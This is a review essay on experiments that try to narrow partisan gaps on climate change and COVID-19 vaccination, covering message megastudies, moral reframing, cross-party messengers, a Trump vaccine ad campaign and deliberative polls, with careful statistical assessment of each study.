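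The team first ran five replications of three of the strategies, with 3,216 people in all, and found only limited evidence that the messages persuaded anyone. But these replications were small, so weak results are unsurprising even if the messages worked a little. If each replication compared two equal groups of about 320 people, its estimate had a standard error of about 0.08 standard deviations, and it had only about a one in four chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

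The researchers who ran the original studies could then revise their messages. Several of them, including Matthew Feinberg, Sander van der Linden and C. V. Wolsko, also coauthored the paper by Voelkel and colleagues, so it is hard to argue that unsympathetic researchers spoiled the messages.

### Effects on opinion

The main experiment had 13,544 participants, matched to the American population on demographics. Each person either saw one of the ten messages or was in the control group. Before and after, participants answered questions about their belief in climate change, concern about it, support for climate policy and intentions to act politically. Six messages significantly raised more than one of these measures, by 1 to 4 percentage points.

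The message that raised belief the most, by 3.1 points, stated the scientific consensus and warned readers about fake debates that make scientists seem divided, according to ScienceUpFirst, a science communication project. A message about keeping American land pure raised concern the most, by 2.5 points. Presenting climate action as a way to preserve the American way of life raised political intentions by 3.7 points. These figures come from the summary, which also reports that six of the ten messages had a positive effect on belief, seven on concern, six on policy support and eight on intentions. One message, labeled "warmth framing", lowered concern by 0.8 points.

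Even the best of these effects is only slightly larger than the average in earlier research. In *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021) pooled 76 experiments, including the consensus experiments described earlier, with 76,033 participants in total. The average effect was 0.08 standard deviations. Climate beliefs on a 100-point scale often have a standard deviation of around 25 points, so a rise of 3.1 points would be about 0.12 standard deviations. Rode and colleagues found no significant difference between political groups. Policy support was harder to move than belief, and messages designed to create doubt about climate change had larger effects than messages designed to promote belief in it.

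Voelkel and colleagues also found little difference between the parties. According to the summary, 12 of 90 tests for a party difference were significant. Chance alone would produce four or five, so a few of the differences are probably real, but they must be fairly small. The experiment had a better than 99% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which implies a standard error of at most 0.023, or about 0.046 for a party difference. If a message moved one party by 0.05 standard deviations more than the other, the experiment would have detected this only about one time in five, but that difference is little more than one point on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points.

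The summary also puts the best message's effect on belief at about 14% of the polarization gap, which implies a gap of about 22 points. The message moved both parties by similar amounts, so the gap stayed about the same rather than shrinking by 14%. A campaign could close 14% of the gap with this message only if every Republican read it, no Democrat did, and the effect lasted.

People's initial concern predicted their response to the messages better than party did. It made a significant difference in 26 of 90 tests, and people who were already concerned generally responded more strongly. Because Democrats are more concerned to begin with, this makes the partisan gap harder to narrow.

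### Moral reframing

These results cast some doubt on moral reframing, the idea that conservatives would accept environmental messages framed in terms of conservative values. The idea draws on Moral Foundations Theory, which separates morals that protect individuals (care and fairness) from "binding" morals that hold groups together (loyalty, authority and purity). Liberals rely mostly on the first set, and conservatives rely on the second more than liberals do.

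*Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023) reviews the original evidence. Feinberg and Willer (2013) found that environmental videos and newspaper articles appealed mostly to care and harm. They then tested a message that called pollution disgusting and urged people to preserve the purity of the places they live in. It raised conservatives' support for environmental laws and their belief in global warming more than a message about caring for the environment did. Wolsko and colleagues (2016) reported smaller political divides in climate attitudes, intentions to conserve and donations after appeals to civic duty and American tradition than after a message about reducing harm.

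Most of this research compared conservative moral appeals with liberal ones. That comparison can't show whether the conservative appeals attract conservatives or the liberal ones repel them.

In a preregistered study, Kim and colleagues therefore tested the binding morals against a neutral message, a plain request to protect the environment. They wrote separate messages about loyalty, authority and purity, and in a pilot study 64% to 70% of participants matched each one to its intended moral from a list of six. They then gave 705 Americans one of the four messages. In the neutral group, intention to conserve was 0.15 points lower for each step toward the conservative end of a seven-point scale. If the theory is right, the binding messages should have flattened this slope, but none did so significantly. The loyalty message flattened it by 0.03, while the purity and authority messages made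 it steeper by 0.03 and 0.06.

This failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the confidence intervals include large effects. The interval for the purity message includes a flattening of 0.08, about half the slope, and the interval for loyalty includes 0.14, nearly all of it. Only about 215 participants were conservative, or roughly 54 in each group. Kim and colleagues considered their sample large enough because they expected the messages to remove at least half of the slope, in line with the earlier studies. They also suggest that appealing to a single moral value may not be enough to persuade conservatives, since some of the earlier messages combined several. However, in an unpublished preregistered study, Crawford (2018) failed to replicate a key experiment by Wolsko and colleagues that had combined several values.

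The much larger registered report is better evidence, and it supports only part of the theory. Purity language persuaded people, and it raised concern more than any other message did. But the messages written for conservatives did not work especially well on conservatives. Voelkel and colleagues could not tell why the best messages worked, because those messages increased several things at once, including patriotism, disgust, the sense that climate change threatens the American way of life and the feeling that it matters personally.

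Supporters of moral reframing could fairly object that the experiment tested only short texts. Reinhart and Pobis report that the researchers accept this limit, don't rule out that untested messages or entirely different approaches would do more, and plan field experiments with the most effective messages. Jan Voelkel, the lead author, compares a message to a session of physical therapy, which shows what would have to change but does not fix the problem permanently. Still, the objection does little to support the original claims, because the experiments that made moral reframing famous also used short texts. The claim that long or repeated appeals to conservative values would narrow the gap is new and needs its own evidence.

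### Sixty-three countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test of eleven messages and exercises proposed by behavioral scientists, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one that raised belief most described recent natural disasters in the participant's own country and asked how climate change affected their community. It raised belief by 2.3 points out of 100, but average belief was already about 86, which left little room to rise. Writing a letter for a child to read in 25 years raised policy support by 2.6 points. Gloomy facts about climate impacts raised the share of people willing to post climate information on social media by 12 percentage points.

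Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, split the data from 60 of these countries by ideology. In the control group, belief averaged 80.7 among the more liberal half of each country and 74.2 among the more conservative half. None of the eleven interventions significantly changed this gap. The binding-morals message significantly raised belief among liberals but not among conservatives, the reverse of what moral reframing predicts. However, the difference in effect between the two groups was not significant, so this result is at most suggestive.

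One intervention, the gloomy facts, widened the gap in policy support. It lowered support among conservatives, and its effects on conservatives and liberals differed by 1.7 points (p = 0.033). With eleven interventions tested, one borderline result like this could easily be chance.

The effects also seemed to vary widely between countries. Telling people what share of their compatriots see climate change as a global emergency raised belief by 5% in the United States and Denmark, but lowered it by 7% in Romania and 5% in India. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues suggest that theories from rich Western countries may therefore not apply elsewhere. They may be right, but the national figures are poor evidence for this. The Romanian sample had 411 people, about 34 in each of twelve conditions. If their answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the Romanian estimate would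 be about 6 points, so a drop of 7 may be noise. The American increase is much more credible because nearly 8,000 Americans took part.

### Donations, trees and letters

Voelkel and colleagues also measured donations to pro-environmental organizations, because people can say they are worried about the climate without giving anything up. None of the ten messages increased donations. According to the summary, the consensus message that increased belief the most lowered donations by about 4 points, and a message about the gains from climate action lowered them among Republicans. The first result would be a striking backfire, but it needs replication. Even if none of the ten messages had any effect, testing each at the usual 5% level would give a better than one in five chance that at least one appeared to reduce donations.

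Participants in the 63-country study were asked for effort instead of money. They could search screens of numbers for certain combinations, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page they finished, up to eight. No intervention increased tree planting, and several reduced it. Those that reduced it also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent, five interventions appeared to increase planting, including the consensus and binding-morals messages. But people partly choose how long they spend on a message, so random assignment no longer fully protects the adjusted comparison from bias.

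The tree task also produced the clearest evidence in any of these studies that climate messages can create a political divide. Liberals and conservatives in the control group differed in their climate beliefs but planted almost the same number of trees, 5.0 and 5.1 on average. Eight of the eleven interventions significantly reduced planting among conservatives, and four did so among liberals. For six interventions, the drop was significantly larger among conservatives, even after an adjustment for time. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues suggest that conservatives may plant trees for other reasons, such as protecting nature, and do less when someone presents the task as a solution to climate change. The study did not test this explanation. It covered only one behavior, and the final analysis leaves out more than a third of the people who finished the study.

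The lack of an increase in tree planting is only weak evidence that participants were telling researchers what they wanted to hear, because sincere changes in attitude this small would barely affect behavior. In the control group, even among the most liberal participants, each extra point of belief went with only about 1.7% higher odds of planting more trees. A 2.3-point rise in belief would then raise the odds by about 4%, which is probably too little to detect even with 5,000 people in each condition.

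In a third megastudy, some interventions did increase actions that take effort. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans, with a control group that watched a video about tying knots. The most consistent intervention described successful climate campaigns and the happiness people get from taking part. It raised public advocacy, such as joining a climate group or committing to attend a march, by 10 points and political advocacy by 6. A message about patriotism and the American way of life raised the odds of writing to a representative by 27%, or from about 41% of people in the control group to about 47%.

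In the same study, the purity appeal raised real donations the most, by 7% of the maximum amount. It described America's national parks as sacred places that warming was spoiling and asked people to write about whether nature should be kept pure. Participants gave away money that the researchers had provided, which is easier than giving their own. The result is hard to reconcile with the registered report, where a purity message raised concern but no message raised donations. One plausible reason is that the purity exercise in this study took up to five minutes and had people write down their own reasons, which takes more effort than reading a text. Nobody has compared the two formats directly.

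Goldwert and colleagues emphasize that the purity appeal also worked among Republicans, raising their financial advocacy, a combination of donating and committing to leave banks that fund fossil fuels, by 7 points. The increase across the whole sample was 6 points, so the appeal seems to have raised advocacy by similar amounts across parties rather than closing the gap between them.

Most of the other interventions had little detectable effect on Republicans, while many worked on Democrats, which would widen the gap between the parties. But the estimates for Republicans were less precise. Each condition included about 360 Republicans, and the confidence interval for the purity appeal ran from 2 to 11 points. The study could reliably detect only effects of about 6 points or more among Republicans, and few interventions had effects that large in either party.

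Goldwert and colleagues invited all participants back two weeks later, and about a quarter responded. The researchers detected no difference in advocacy between the control group and any other group, but with so few people left they could not tell whether the effects had faded.

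## Messengers from the audience's own side

The megastudies changed the content of climate messages, while other researchers have kept the facts much the same and changed the speaker. Many Republicans distrust both climate scientists and Democratic politicians, so they might find the same facts more believable coming from a Republican congressman, an evangelical or a retired general.

### Evidence and cues

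A Republican politician who calls climate change a serious problem can influence a Republican listener in two different ways.

A politician's warning can itself be evidence of a risk. Most people expect Democratic politicians to warn about the climate, so one more warning gives a doubtful listener little reason to reconsider. A Republican who gives the same warning may lose votes and donors over it, so the listener may reasonably conclude that something convinced the politician.

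An example with made-up numbers shows how much this can matter under Bayes' rule. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that climate change is a serious problem, and expects a Democratic politician to give a warning with probability 0.95 if it is serious and 0.85 if it is not. Hearing the warning raises the 20% to (0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.8), or 22%. For a Republican politician, the listener puts the two probabilities at 0.10 and 0.01, so the same warning raises the 20% to 71%. Rarity alone isn't enough, though. If the listener suspects that some Republicans say such things for attention, so that the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.08, the warning raises the 20% to only 24%.

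The statement can also be a party cue. Listeners then follow it because it tells them where their party stands, without learning anything about the climate. James Druckman, who studied Republican endorsements of COVID-19 vaccines, reports in Northwestern University's *Want to vaccinate more Americans* (2021) that people followed the endorsements "because they would do what they were told." Party cues can also promote false claims. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts*, a review, describes an experiment on 316 people in which Donald Trump's anti-vaccine tweets made his supporters more hesitant about vaccines than his tweets about golf did.

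If a Republican's warning is good evidence because the speaker risks something by giving it, it should persuade Democrats and independents too. If it is only a party cue, it should persuade Republicans but have no effect on Democrats, or repel them.

### Corrections from Republicans

*Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018), an article on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, describes experiments in which the political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs compared speakers directly. In the main experiment, 1,338 people recruited through Mechanical Turk read that Senator Inhofe considered climate science unsettled. One group read nothing more. The other three also read a rebuttal that cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the agreement among scientists. Benegal and Scruggs kept the wording nearly identical but attributed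 the rebuttal to scientists for one group, Democratic politicians for another and Republican politicians for the third.

Republicans and independents were most likely to accept the science when the rebuttal came from Republicans. The Republican source was up to 15% more persuasive than the scientists on whether climate change is a serious problem. Democrats also agreed more with a Republican source than with a Democratic one. This is hard to explain as a party cue, but it fits the idea that people give extra weight to statements that could hurt the speaker. UConn's press release *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* adds that corrections reduced the gap between the parties.

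In an earlier pilot study, about 970 people rated their agreement that the climate is warming on a ten-point scale. Among those who read only a Republican senator's denial, Democrats averaged 8.7 and Republicans 6.4. Among those who also read a correction from Republicans, the averages were 8.9 and 7.6. The correction narrowed the gap between the parties from 2.3 points to 1.3, one of the largest reductions in the literature on climate messages.

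I would not put much weight on the exact figure, because each group contained only about 60 Republicans. A correction from scientists raised the Republican average to 7.2, and the difference between 7.6 and 7.2 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.5. The pilot therefore shows that a correction from a Republican works better than no correction, but not that it works better than one from scientists. The main experiment controlled the wording better but had only slightly more Republicans, about 67 per group if they were spread evenly.

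The pilot also measured belief that human activity causes climate change. The partisan gap was 1.7 points after the Republican correction and 2.9 without it, but about a third of that difference came from Democrats, who averaged 8.0 with the correction and 8.4 without it. Their drop may be chance, but if it is real, the correction narrowed the gap partly by making Democrats less convinced.

Everyone in these experiments first read a denial by a Republican senator, so some of the benefit may come from undoing the damage that denial had just done. The results are still useful, since Republicans do hear such denials in real life. But the experiments didn't measure how far a Republican speaker would move people who had not just heard one.

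### A month of ads in two districts

In a 2021 study, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues at Yale's climate communication program tested conservative speakers in an online campaign rather than within a survey. According to The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters, they worked in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta. They randomly assigned the ZIP codes in each district either to receive videos from the campaign, called New Climate Voices, or to receive none.

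The campaign ran from July 19 to August 20, 2019, on Facebook, YouTube and other websites. Its speakers were Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical climate scientist; Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general; Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina; and Jerry Taylor, the Republican president of a centrist think tank. Keys talked about how rising seas affect military bases. Inglis, according to the environmental news outlet Grist, argued that climate action could create jobs and wealth without necessarily making government bigger. An advertising company used predictive models to aim the videos at conservatives with moderate views on climate. People in the ZIP codes where the ads ran saw about seven videos on average.

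Goldberg and colleagues surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 afterwards, half of them in ZIP codes with ads. The second group included 540 Republicans and 418 Democrats. The Journalist's Resource gives these results:

| Percentage who agree that | Republicans, no ads | Republicans, ads | Democrats, no ads | Democrats, ads | Gap, no ads | Gap, ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
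| Global warming is real | 33 | 40 | 87 | 93 | 54 | 53 |
| People cause it | 19 | 29 | 76 | 85 | 57 | 56 |
| It will harm future generations | 25 | 41 | not given | not given | – | – |

These changes among Republicans are well above the 5 points that Coppock considers typical for a persuasive message in a survey. Grist also reports that Republicans' worry about global warming rose by 13 points. But Democrats moved almost as much on both questions with figures for each party, so the gap fell by only one point, which counts as a parallel shift by the definition used here.

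The data are too imprecise to support a stronger conclusion. If half of each party's respondents lived in ZIP codes with ads, the standard error of the one-point change in the gap is about 5 points. The true gap could easily have narrowed by 10 points or widened by 8. The real uncertainty is greater, because the researchers randomized ZIP codes, not individuals, and neighbors tend to have similar opinions.

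The gap may have narrowed more on the third question. Goldberg and colleagues reported increases among Democrats in only two areas and attributed the overall results mainly to Republicans. If Democrats' views on harm to future generations did not change, the gap there shrank by 16 points.

The increase among Democrats is odd because the company aimed the ads at moderate conservatives, so Democrats should have seen fewer of them, and their beliefs were already high. The ads may have reached Democrats anyway and persuaded them too. Or the ZIP codes with ads may have happened to contain people who were more worried about climate, in which case the estimated effects on Republicans are also too large. The survey before the campaign was meant to guard against this, but its 1,600 respondents were too few to rule out differences of a few points.

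*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments on political campaign advertising in which the average effect was zero. I expect a replication to find a smaller effect than 16 points, although beliefs about climate may be easier to change than votes, and seven videos in a month is a lot of exposure.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the speakers from the effect of their arguments. The videos combined conservative speakers with conservative arguments about freedom and national security, and no participants heard the same arguments from a Democrat or an unknown narrator. The researchers did not measure how long the effects lasted.

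### Trump and the vaccine

COVID-19 vaccines gave researchers a better chance to test endorsements, because the relevant speaker was obvious and governments record vaccinations. In surveys that Larsen and colleagues ran in 2021, about 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in Trump's advice about the vaccine. By late summer, only 23% had as much confidence in their own doctor's advice, and 11% in the scientific community's. A message about what doctors think raised vaccination in the Czech trial, but it would have had much less trust to draw on among these Republicans.

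Two survey experiments suggested that vaccine endorsements from Republican leaders help. Sophia Pink and colleagues (2021) found that showing Republicans endorsements from their party's leaders raised their intention to get vaccinated. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) studied 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Some watched an expert present facts about the vaccine, and others watched Trump endorse it. Those who watched Trump were 85% more likely than a control group to say "yes" as opposed to "no" when asked if they intended to get vaccinated. Because this is a relative increase and the groups had perhaps 130 people each, it could mean that only a modest number of additional people said yes.

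Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, reached a much less favorable conclusion from ten experiments with 85,191 people. In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, they asked people whether they would take one and told some of them who endorsed it. Naming Trump lowered the share who said they were likely to take it by 9 points on average, making Democrats less willing and strong Republicans more willing. Naming Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, raised willingness by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

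This looks like only a party cue. Trump was president and running for re-election, and the question described a vaccine that his government had approved on a fast track. He would have had nothing to lose by endorsing it, so his endorsement gave Democrats no evidence that the vaccine was good. A cue like this can narrow the gap between two parties' averages if it repels the party that was more willing to be vaccinated, but only by making some people less willing.

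By spring 2021 many Republicans had turned against the vaccine, so a Trump endorsement went against what people expected from his side. Baxter-King and colleagues repeated the test at that point on 7,249 unvaccinated people, with eight different endorsers or pairs of endorsers. None clearly raised intentions to get vaccinated. Joe Biden's endorsement lowered them by about 10 points and Barack Obama's by 11, among unvaccinated Democrats as well as Republicans.

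This is hard to reconcile with the two earlier studies. Baxter-King and colleagues told participants only who had endorsed the vaccine, while Robertson's participants watched Trump make the case. The studies also differed in size. Only about 800 people of all parties saw each endorser in the spring experiment, so the researchers could easily have missed a gain of several points among Republicans.

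Plain information did better in the same project. In fall 2022, telling vaccinated people about an expected winter surge and the benefits of a booster raised their intention to get one by 8 points, and their intention to get one for their children by 16 points. Neither effect differed detectably by party. Other messages, such as details about how contagious the Delta variant was, had no effect on either party. Baxter-King and colleagues count both kinds of result as persuasion in parallel, though in two of the five information experiments they could not rule out a party difference of 10 points.

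### From intentions to vaccinations

Larsen and colleagues tested whether Trump's endorsement affected actual vaccinations. Their 27-second ad, made from news clips, showed Trump telling Fox News that he would recommend the vaccine to "a lot of people that don't want to get it." They randomly chose about half of 2,168 counties to receive the ad. Fewer than half of residents in each county were fully vaccinated, and the sample left out Texas and the most populous counties. In October 2021 they spent just under $100,000 showing the ad 11.6 million times on YouTube, most often on the Fox News channel.

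In the 1,014 counties with ads and usable data, the campaign led to an estimated 103 additional first doses per county, or about 104,000 in total. That would be one dollar per additional vaccination, far less than the roughly $24 spent in a Swedish trial that paid people to get vaccinated.

But the standard error is 79 doses, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50 fewer doses per county to about 260 more. Larsen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.097 from a one-tailed test, which counts only increases as evidence. The usual two-tailed test gives about 0.19. They justify this choice by arguing that a pro-vaccine ad could not plausibly put people off. I'm not convinced, because naming Trump as an endorser lowered intentions in the 2020 experiment. The result also weakens when they give larger counties more weight, and it depends on an adjustment for county population that they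 added after the campaign.

The point estimate is also suspiciously large. The ad reached about 6 million people, so the estimate implies that one viewer in 58 got vaccinated because of it. Most viewers skipped the ad before the end, and many were presumably vaccinated already. I think the ad probably did some good, but that the true effect was well below 103 doses per county.

Even if the estimated effect is accurate, the campaign would have barely changed the national gap. In October 2021, 91% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans were vaccinated, a gap of 29 points. There were very roughly 40 million unvaccinated Republican adults. If all 104,000 additional doses had gone to them, the share of Republicans who were vaccinated would have risen by about 0.1 points. A bigger budget would help, but probably not in proportion, since the first ads go to the people most likely to watch them.

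The ad seems to have worked better where Trump was less popular. Its effect was about 260 doses larger in counties where support for Trump was below the sample's median of 69% than in counties above it. The difference is only borderline significant (standard error 155). If it is real, one explanation is social pressure, because people in the most conservative places who liked Trump's advice would still have had to go against their neighbors.

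### Trust in scientists

A more ambitious aim is to make conservatives trust scientists themselves, so that every later message works better. Altenmuller et al. (2024), in *Explaining polarized trust in scientists*, propose that people trust scientists who they think share their politics, and that conservatives distrust scientists because they see scientists as liberal. *Representation in Science and Trust in Scientists in the USA* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other groups with low trust, such as women, who trust female scientists more than male ones.

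In a registered report with 7,800 participants, *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), Vukašin Gligorić, Gerben van Kleef and Bastiaan Rutjens tested whether this could be put to use. In an earlier pilot survey, people who were one standard deviation more conservative trusted scientists about 0.17 standard deviations less on average, a fairly small difference. The difference was largest for climate scientists. Conservatives trusted economists and computer scientists slightly more than liberals did, which fits the idea that scientists' perceived politics affect trust.

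The main study gave conservatives one of five short texts, none of which increased their trust in scientists. One text described scientists as protecting order and stability in the communities people love, and another described their contribution to jobs and the economy. A third said that over 70% of conservatives have high confidence in scientists, and a fourth said that about 400,000 conservatives work as scientists in the United States. The fifth gave examples of respected conservatives who had relied on scientists, such as Henry Kissinger.

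This is good evidence against brief reassurances about scientists. It is weaker evidence against messengers, because no conservative spoke to the participants. The texts described conservatives who trusted science, in two or three unsigned sentences. Two of the texts make claims about what is normal among conservatives, and in a pilot test, people rated the text about conservatives' confidence in scientists only slightly above the middle of the scale for plausibility and appeal. Rutjens concludes in the University of Amsterdam's *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science* (2025) that stronger interventions are needed, ones that show people what science can do for their own lives.

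*Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026) is a larger test that is under way. The researchers published its plan in April 2026, before data collection began, and no results appear to be available yet. In one of the 20 interventions, "Former skeptics," Inglis and a television meteorologist explain how they changed their minds about climate change. Others include a consensus message, a text on how insurers and other companies rely on climate projections, and three chatbots. All participants answer the same questions, so the researchers can compare a Republican messenger with a consensus message and check whether either works better on Republicans.

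They will also contact people again after about a week, but only in the control group and the five groups with the strongest initial effects. Those five effects will partly be due to luck, so some of the fading a week later will be a statistical artifact rather than a change in opinion.

### What a messenger can and can't do

A messenger from one side narrows the gap only if that side's views shift more than the other's. This can happen because the other side already scores near the top of the scale, ignores the speaker, or never sees the message. The Yale researchers could control only who saw the message, by aiming ads at conservatives. Showing the same videos to everyone might shift both parties together, judging by the figures for Democrats.

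Both field experiments also concentrated on people who were easier to persuade. Goldberg chose mixed districts because people there are more used to hearing opposing views, and the ads went to conservatives with middling opinions on climate. Larsen and colleagues found the clearest signs of an effect in the less strongly pro-Trump counties. If 30% of Republicans are persuadable and a campaign raises belief among them by 16 points without affecting the rest, belief across the party rises by about 5 points. That would narrow a 54-point gap with Democrats to 49 points if Democrats stayed where they were. The reduction would be worthwhile, but the gap between Democrats and the most committed Republicans would not change.

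The method also needs people willing to speak, and the personal risk that makes them credible also makes them scarce. Inglis lost a Republican primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change. None of the four people in the Yale videos still had to win a primary. Benegal and Scruggs could attribute a correction to any Republican they chose, but a real campaign has to find a Republican who agrees to give it.

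Statements from the first few Republicans to accept climate science carry the most weight as evidence because they are surprising. If many more Republicans followed, each statement would be less surprising, but together they would signal that the party had changed its position. Party leaders helped divide the public on climate, so such a change might do more to reunite it than any single ad. This is hard to test in an experiment because researchers can't randomize what party leaders believe.

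Trump's vaccine endorsement shows how hard it is to persuade people through a messenger from their own side. He had more influence over unvaccinated Republicans than any other source in the surveys, and he had told Fox News that he recommended the vaccine. But he did little to publicize that recommendation after leaving office, and when he endorsed vaccines or boosters at events in fall 2021, his supporters booed.

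## Deliberative polls on climate and energy

In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a representative sample of the public, bring those people together for a weekend to discuss an issue with balanced briefing materials and opposing experts, and then survey them again. The messages and ads described so far took only a few minutes at a time. James Fishkin, a Stanford political scientist, developed the method more than thirty years ago and counts 160 uses of it around the world. Two of these polls asked Americans about climate policy, and in both, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many questions. It is less clear how long this lasted or what it implies about people who did not take part.

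### From the first survey to the last

For both American polls, the survey organization NORC at the University of Chicago gave a questionnaire to people from AmeriSpeak, its standing panel of randomly selected households, and some of them were then invited to the event. In Salon's interview *Deliberative democracy*, Fishkin says the organizers don't reveal the topic when recruiting, because people who already care about an issue would be more likely to come.

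Participants receive a briefing document with arguments for and against each proposal. The organizers randomly assign them to groups of about ten to thirteen people, and a moderator takes each group through the arguments. The group then agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. The experts only answer questions. Group discussions and panels alternate in blocks of about 90 minutes. Nobody has to announce a position, and there is no vote. At the end, everyone answers the original questions again in a confidential questionnaire. A control group from the same survey panel answers both questionnaires without reading the briefing or joining a discussion.

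Mailing people the briefing would be much cheaper than holding a deliberative poll, but Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, give three reasons against it. First, when earlier deliberative polls tested the parts of the process separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Second, they argue that information alone is likely to backfire among partisans. Third, they want to know what people would think under good conditions for considering an issue, and balanced information is only one of those conditions. The first reason is stronger than the second, because messages rarely backfire in the experiments on persuasion.

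### Dallas, 2019

The first of the two polls, America in One Room, brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, and 523 of them completed the final survey. The control group had 844 people. Participants rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).

Fishkin and colleagues classified 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans had chosen opposite ends of the scale, and most members of each party who took a side agreed with their own party's extreme. After the weekend, the party averages were closer on 22 of the 26. Fishkin and colleagues count 20 on which the parties converged significantly compared with the control group, whose answers barely changed. They included a proposal to rejoin the Trans-Pacific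 Partnership, a trade agreement, because both parties ended up in favor, although the gap between them did not shrink significantly. Without it, the total is 19.

Six of the 26 proposals concerned the environment, and on these the parties converged less than the totals suggest.

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 8.9 → 9.1 | 3.7 → 4.5 | 5.2 → 4.5 |
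| Cut emissions beyond the Paris targets | 8.5 → 8.7 | 4.2 → 4.9 | 4.3 → 3.7 |
| Use taxes or market incentives to cut emissions | 8.0 → 8.2 | 4.2 → 5.2 | 3.8 → 3.0 |
| A Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 → 3.2 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.1 → 3.3 |
| Require zero carbon emissions from cars, trucks and buses | 6.9 → 6.1 | 3.3 → 3.2 | 3.7 → 2.9 |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed significantly on the Paris agreement, taxes and vehicles. On vehicles, it narrowed because Democrats became less supportive while Republicans' views stayed the same. Across all six climate proposals, the average gap fell from 4.1 points to 3.7, or by about 9%, compared with a third on the five polarized immigration proposals. Climate was only one of five topics that participants had to cover that weekend.

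Fishkin and colleagues also report that the people with the most extreme views moved toward the other side on all 26 proposals. Much of this would have happened anyway, since people who answered 0 or 10 could only move inward, and some would have given a milder answer if asked again the next day. But on all 26 proposals, extreme participants changed significantly more than people with extreme views in the control group.

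The convergence did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months later. They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into one score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Participants had moved a long way back toward their original positions, and their remaining changes disappeared when compared with the control group's. The warmer feelings toward the other party that they had reported in Dallas also faded.

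Participants did seem to vote differently from controls, however. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among participants and by 4 points among controls. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than controls, knew more about politics and were more likely to think their opinions were worth hearing.

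Biden's share was more than ten points higher among participants, but the researchers estimate that the change in policy views over the weekend accounts for only about two points of this. They found no significant effect on intentions to vote for Biden through attention to the campaign, political knowledge or confidence in one's opinions. It would also be surprising if the weekend moved votes by that much a year later, when its effects on policy views were no longer detectable. The participants may already have differed from the control group in ways that the researchers' checks missed.

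### The climate and energy poll of 2021

The second poll, in September 2021, dealt only with climate and energy. NORC recruited 962 participants and a separate control group of 661. This time people met by video in 104 small groups, with software developed at Stanford instead of human moderators. The software ran the queue of speakers, gave each person 45 seconds at a time, prompted quiet members to speak, stepped in when someone was uncivil, and polled the group on whether it had discussed a proposal enough to move on. The discussions took 12 hours in all, according to *A1R Climate and Energy*, on the website of Helena, the organization that sponsored the event.

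*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), by Fishkin and four colleagues, reports that participants changed their answers significantly on 66 of 72 questions. Almost all of the changes favored doing more about climate change, and members of both parties generally moved in the same direction. By the end, most Republicans supported "serious action to reduce greenhouse gases" and much faster adoption of renewable energy, but most still had doubts about a firm 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas.

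Democrats became more supportive of a new generation of nuclear power plants. On this issue they moved toward Republicans, who have generally been more pro-nuclear.

To measure polarization, Fishkin's team combined the most divisive questions into a policy score, where 0 is the most favorable to climate action and 10 the least. Only 9 questions met the 2019 definition of extreme polarization, so the team relaxed it and used 27 questions on which at least 15% of each party had chosen opposite ends of the scale. The results with the original 9 were similar but noisier.

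Participants' answers changed significantly compared with the control group's on 22 of the 27 questions. That count would include questions on which opposing groups shifted equally in the same direction, so it doesn't show that their views converged.

Better evidence of convergence is that participants who were more conservative at the start moved further toward climate action. Those who began just left of center on the policy score moved a little. The control group showed no similar pattern. Republicans made up most of the conservative end, so they accounted for most of the shift. On many questions, their support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats had less room to move because many already stood near the end of the scale that favors climate action.

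Beliefs followed the same pattern. Agreement with four statements about climate change being a problem rose only among participants, and it rose most among the most conservative, which narrowed the political gap. Worry about the environment also rose only among participants, but more evenly across the political spectrum, so the gap in worry changed less.

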